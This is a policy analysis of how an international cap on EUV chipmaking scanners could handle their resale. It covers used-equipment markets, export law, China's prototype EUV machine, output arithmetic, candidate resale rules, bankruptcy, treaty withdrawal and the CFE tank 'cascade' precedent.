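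In the online discussion *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, Chen called the move somewhat surprising. Another member quoted Intel as saying that shipping older tools between its fabs is a normal way to extend their useful life. Others thought the move was a first for EUV and attributed it to a shortage of new scanners.

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, may have made the first real sale. It had two EUV machines when it gave up developing 7 nm chips in August 2018. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reported that the company hadn't decided what to do with them and would consult ASML. A reader's comment on AnandTech in February 2024 claims that GlobalFoundries' chief executive later said in an interview that the company had sold one and returned the other to ASML at a reduced price. The comment gives no buyer,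 date or amount, so it is only a lead to follow up and not evidence of a sale.

A broker, Moov, has also advertised a used EUV scanner. The listing, *ASML TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, gives no seller, location, price or year of manufacture, and describes the machine's operational status as unknown. Moov's listings for DUV tools can be far more detailed. For example, *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1700Fi* states that the laser has 90.5% of its life left and gives the lens errors to a hundredth of a nanometre. The EUV listing has too little information to value the scanner, and it doesn't show that a sale took place or even that Moov had access to the machine.

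### How used DUV tools change hands

DUV tools have a second-hand market, and ASML is only one of the sellers. ASML's *Refurbished systems* lists contacts for each region and one for surplus machines worldwide. ASML had refurbished and resold more than 600 systems by the end of 2025 (ASML, 2025). It negotiates every buy-back separately and says it therefore can't give customers standard information about what they can do with a machine at the end of its life.

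Brokers such as Moov offer transport, transaction insurance and refurbishment. Chipmakers also sell scanners directly. Infineon's *ASML-AT1250 DUV193nm* offers a 2003 scanner in Dresden with only one working wafer stage. Infineon sells it as is, and the buyer must pay to disconnect, pack and move the machine, which weighs almost 19 tonnes.

Fear of sanctions can stop this trade without any formal ban. Mobile World Live, citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had kept used machines in warehouses since 2022 instead of selling them, according to three traders of second-hand equipment. One source said the companies worried that the machines would end up in China and cause trouble with Washington, and another said that some Chinese buyers had resold equipment to Russia. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* describes a narrower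 halt that covered only Chinese buyers. Samsung told the newspaper that it followed American export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

If the traders are right, usable machines stood idle because their owners couldn't predict how officials would react. A vague resale rule in an EUV cap could leave scanners idle for the same reason.

### What export law requires today

Under current export law, the treatment of a resale depends mostly on whether the machine crosses a border, and its age makes no difference. The EU's dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed equipment, new or used, from the EU. The list includes lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nm, and their specially designed components. The Dutch government has banned exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres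 for the American Enterprise Institute.

An owner can sell a scanner from one EU country to another without a licence, as long as the sales documents identify it as a controlled item. Intel could therefore sell a scanner in Ireland to imec in Belgium with little paperwork.

Most EUV scanners are probably in Taiwan and South Korea. The Dutch government has little legal control over them after delivery, unless the original export licence set conditions for resale. Both places have their own export licensing systems for sensitive equipment.

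American rules can cover the re-export of a machine from one foreign country to another, even if it has never been in the United States. They apply if the machine contains enough controlled American parts or counts as a direct product of certain American technology. Whether the rules cover a particular scanner depends on its components and destination. Fedasiuk and Torres would use these rules to control more Dutch-made lithography tools only if diplomacy failed.

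A sale within one country usually needs no permission, because the machine does not cross a border. The main exception involves machines covered by US rules. The owner of such a machine in Taiwan, for instance, may need an American licence to sell it to a Taiwanese company on a restricted list.

China's trade in DUV tools shows why sales within a country matter. Current controls keep the most advanced immersion tools out of China entirely, but bar only certain named companies from buying less advanced ones. According to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), the barred companies can still use machines bought before the controls, or illegally obtain machines from companies that are allowed to buy them. If officials approve only the first buyer, they can lose track of a machine the first time it is resold.

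Components are harder to track than whole machines. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that a buyer could import restricted parts through other countries and assemble a machine domestically. They think this is much harder than buying a complete tool, so they would control whole tools first and components later.

### Second-hand parts in China's EUV prototype

Second-hand parts seem to have been essential to the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that Reuters revealed in December 2025. In the Reuters text reposted on SemiWiki, two people said parts from older ASML machines on secondary markets had allowed China to build it. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* adds that engineers used parts recovered from ASML, Nikon and Canon lithography tools, often bought in China through platforms such as Alibaba Auction. TrendForce reports that some of the Nikon and Canon components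 were under export restrictions.

All of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and nobody has published a list of the parts. The older ASML machines were most likely DUV tools. None of the accounts mentions parts from an EUV scanner, and ASML says it has never shipped one to China.

The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the machine was still years from production, and CNAS warns that Beijing has overstated breakthroughs in chip equipment before.

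A ban on reselling EUV scanners would probably not have prevented any of this. China already has plenty of DUV tools to take apart, and Chinese entities bought 70% of the immersion systems that ASML sold in 2024, according to CNAS. The project lacks precision optics like those from Zeiss, which no DUV tool can supply. A used set of EUV mirrors could therefore help it far more than another stage or circuit board, and its engineers might learn something about how Zeiss makes mirrors even from a damaged one. Negotiators should treat EUV optics as strictly as complete scanners and leave pumps and cabinets to ordinary export law.

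### What a sale does to the world's output

A sale changes output if the buyer uses the scanner more or less than the seller would have. Let T be its rated throughput, and let uₛ and u_b be the share of the year's rated capacity that the seller and the buyer would use. Once the scanner is running again, the change in wafer passes per year is

ΔQ = 8,760 × T × (u_b − uₛ)

Suppose a chipmaker uses only 10% of the capacity of an NXE:3600D, rated at 160 wafers an hour, and sells it to one that will use 50%. Output rises by about 560,000 wafer passes a year. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 28,000 finished wafers. If the move takes six months, the new owner makes up the output lost during the move within seven weeks of restarting the machine.

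If both companies would run the scanner at 50% of its capacity, the sale does not increase output, and the move loses about 350,000 passes, enough for 17,500 wafers. The move could also damage the scanner. Trade between busy chipmakers would therefore slightly reduce the world's output.

Resale can have a much larger effect on a single country. If a country with 40 scanners buys ten more from abroad, its fleet grows by 25% while the world's stays the same. A cap on only the world total would not limit this growth.

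### Five possible rules

An agreement could ban resale, allow it freely among members, require a licence for each transfer, give ASML or a public agency the first right to buy, or require owners to retire any scanner they sell. The table shows how each rule would work in four situations.

| Rule | Sale within one country | Sale between members | Sale to a non-member | Insolvent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
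| Ban on resale | blocked; a surplus scanner stays idle | blocked | blocked | creditors can sell only parts or the whole company |
| Free transfer among members | goes ahead, perhaps unseen | goes ahead; one country can accumulate scanners | blocked | highest bidder among members gets it |
| Licence and registration | quick approval; register updated | officials assess the buyer and its country | refused | slower sale with fewer possible buyers |
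| First right of purchase | ASML or agency can step in | ASML or agency can step in | needs a separate ban | a ready buyer, if it has the money |
| Compulsory retirement on sale | scanner destroyed, so owners rarely sell | scanner destroyed, so owners rarely sell | no scanner left to deliver | creditors get little |

All five approaches would keep scanners away from non-members, although a first right of purchase would do so only if the agency bought every scanner that a non-member wanted. Non-members might bid very high under a cap, since they couldn't buy new machines either. Prohibiting sales to them would be cheaper than outbidding them. A country that wanted a scanner could still join the agreement and then buy one.

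### How owners could get around a resale ban

A ban on resale is simple to write, and owners could still use their scanners to make chips for other companies. TSMC already does this, so a chip designer with no scanners can buy finished wafers. A ban is therefore less wasteful than it seems, at least for companies that don't mind where their chips are made.

Owners could also sell a scanner as part of a whole fab. In 2019, GlobalFoundries agreed to sell a fab in New York State to ON Semiconductor for $430 million, according to *GlobalFoundries to Sell 300mm New York Fab to ON Semiconductor* (Shilov, 2019). The buyer paid $100 million at signing and was to pay the rest at the end of 2022, when it would gain full operational control. If that fab had contained EUV scanners, a rule about selling machines might not have covered them, and it would have been unclear for more than three years which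 company held them.

The same problem arises with leases, mergers and sales of a subsidiary. An agreement should therefore define a transfer as any change in a scanner's owner, operator or site. By that definition, Intel made a transfer when it moved a scanner from Oregon to Ireland, even without any payment. The deal with ON Semiconductor would have involved two transfers, one of control and one of ownership.

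The effect of compulsory retirement on owners would depend on the kind of cap. If the agreement bans new deliveries, nobody would pay for a scanner that has to be destroyed, except for any parts the rules let them keep, so the rule would work like a resale ban. Under one-for-one replacement, a used NXE:3600D could be worth buying just for the right to install a new machine, and every sale would replace an old scanner with a faster one. Replacement by rated output would avoid this increase in capacity, but it would still destroy working machines for no good reason.

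### ASML's power over the used market

The buyer of a second-hand scanner depends on ASML's engineers, so ASML could stop almost any sale it disliked by refusing to service the scanner or charging a high price for service. An agreement that allows resale should therefore require ASML to service every registered scanner on similar terms, however its owner acquired it.

A first right of purchase would add to this influence. ASML knows the fault history of each scanner it services, and other bidders don't. They would worry that ASML would let them win only when the machine was in bad shape, so they would bid less or not bid. Requiring sellers to show every bidder the full service record would help, but it wouldn't remove ASML's other advantages.

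One of those advantages is large under one-for-one replacement. If ASML's gross margin on a new NXE scanner is close to its overall 53%, it makes a gross profit of about €122 million on each sale. If retiring an old scanner allowed ASML to sell a new one, it could pay up to that amount for the old machine without losing money. The resale price assumed earlier for a six-year-old NXE:3600D was €60 million, so ASML could outbid most companies that wanted to use the scanner and then scrap it.

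A public agency wouldn't have this motive. If owners sold 1% of 370 scanners each year at €200 million apiece, the agency would need about €740 million a year to buy them all, though it would recover most of that by reselling them. It could also keep some for the common pool of spare parts. Setting the price would be difficult because there are no public sales to compare with. If the agency had to match the best outside offer, a seller could ask a friendly company to make an inflated one. Bidders should have to pay a deposit they would lose if they didn't complete the purchase.

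### If an owner goes bankrupt

The large companies that own most EUV scanners are unlikely to fail. A start-up such as Japan's Rapidus, which received its first EUV scanner in late 2024, is more likely to. A large company could also abandon leading-edge chips, as GlobalFoundries did, and have no further use for its scanners.

Bankruptcy makes any resale rule harder to uphold because creditors want the highest price quickly. The scanner also has to be maintained in the meantime, and under the earlier assumptions its service, energy and floor space cost about €15 million a year. An administrator without that money might let the scanner deteriorate or sell its modules separately, in which case the optics could end up anywhere.

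A strict ban on resale would make scanners harder to finance long before any buyer went bankrupt. A bank will lend against a €200 million scanner if it can seize and resell the machine after a default. If the bank could recover only the value of the parts, it would lend less or charge more interest. That would hurt small companies most, since TSMC and Samsung can pay for scanners from their profits.

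An agency with a first right of purchase would be most useful when a scanner's owner becomes insolvent. It could pay for maintenance from the day of insolvency, give creditors, say, six months to find an approved buyer, and, if they found none, buy the scanner at a price set by independent valuers. Loan contracts would have to mention this procedure so that lenders couldn't later claim a right to sell to anyone they liked.

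### Companies and countries that arrive late

Banning both new deliveries and resale would permanently fix the list of scanner owners. It would protect companies that had bought early from new competitors, and countries with no scanners when the cap began would never get one.

This would also weaken a reason to join. According to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, a positive incentive for membership is being able to make and own chips without provoking a protective response from other states. A country that could never acquire the main machine for making advanced chips would gain much less from joining.

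Unrestricted resale would help newcomers only if they could afford the scanners. A company might have to pay €200 million for each one, build a fab and bid against chipmakers that could start using the machine sooner. The agency could reserve some of the scanners it bought for new entrants, but the world would lose output while they learned to use them. An owner with only one or two scanners also has no spare machine to take parts from when something breaks.

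Newcomers could instead receive a guaranteed share of the wafers that existing fabs produce. That would be cheaper and leave inspectors fewer sites to visit, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that feared losing access in a crisis and so wanted production on its own soil.

### If the buyer later leaves the agreement

A country could buy used scanners as a member and then withdraw. MIRI is cautious about equipment sales because of this risk. Losing ASML's service would reduce the country's gain but not eliminate it.

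Under the earlier middle estimate, a scanner without ASML's help would still produce a total of about 1.3 years' worth of normal output. For the NXE:3600D in the example, that is around 46,000 finished wafers. Each wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, so one scanner could support more than two million of them before losses to defects.

The actual number would be lower if the fab's other equipment also lost foreign service, and higher if the country had stockpiled spare parts. Either way, cutting off service after a withdrawal would come too late to stop the fab from making a large batch of chips.

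A sale can add to this risk, but it reduces the risk if the seller's country is more likely to leave than the buyer's. Licensing officials should therefore compare how likely each country is to leave and consider how many scanners the buyer's country would have after the sale. They might, for example, refuse any purchase that raised a country's total capacity by more than 10% within five years. They should be strictest with the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, because each could disrupt service for everyone else by leaving.

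### The CFE Treaty's "cascade"

NATO combined transfers with destruction when it carried out the CFE Treaty. The alliance divided its allowance of tanks among its members. Some, mainly the United States and Germany, had to give up modern tanks in Europe to stay within their shares, while Greece, Turkey and several other allies still had tanks designed soon after the Second World War. In a process NATO called cascading, the richer countries passed on their surplus tanks, and the recipients destroyed old ones to stay within their own shares.

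The alliance met its limit by losing its worst tanks, so its fighting strength fell less than its number of tanks. Greece and Turkey, which were rivals as well as allies, both ended up with better tanks.

A similar exchange could work for scanners if an agreement required some owners to reduce their fleets. Suppose a chipmaker has to give up ten NXE:3600Ds. Destroying them would cut world capacity by 1,600 wafers an hour. Selling them to a company that destroys ten older scanners, each rated at 135 wafers an hour, would cut it by 1,350. Negotiators who wanted to preserve chip production would welcome the smaller loss, but those who wanted to reduce production would have to require a few more retirements.

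A simple ban on new deliveries doesn't require anyone to destroy a scanner, so there would be no reason for such a chain. The chain also wouldn't help late entrants, because a company with no old scanner has nothing to destroy in return. The agreement would have to give late entrants their own allowance before they could take part.

### A workable rule

Licensed transfer with registration works best in most of these cases. It lets idle scanners reach companies that will use them and gives officials a chance to stop one country from accumulating too many. Its main weakness is delay. Under a cap, a scanner running at half capacity might earn its owner €126 million a year, as assumed earlier, so a year's wait for a decision could cost more than half the machine's price.

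A sale within one country doesn't change the national total, so it could go ahead after 30 days' notice unless officials objected. Inspectors would still check the serial numbers of the frame and optics at both sites. Officials might have 90 days to decide on a sale between members, and would have to publish the criteria they used. If they missed the deadline, the application should go to a joint panel of members, because automatic approval could let a dangerous sale through and automatic refusal would encourage officials to do nothing. The agency would need a right to buy a scanner only when its owner was insolvent or no approved buyer came forward.
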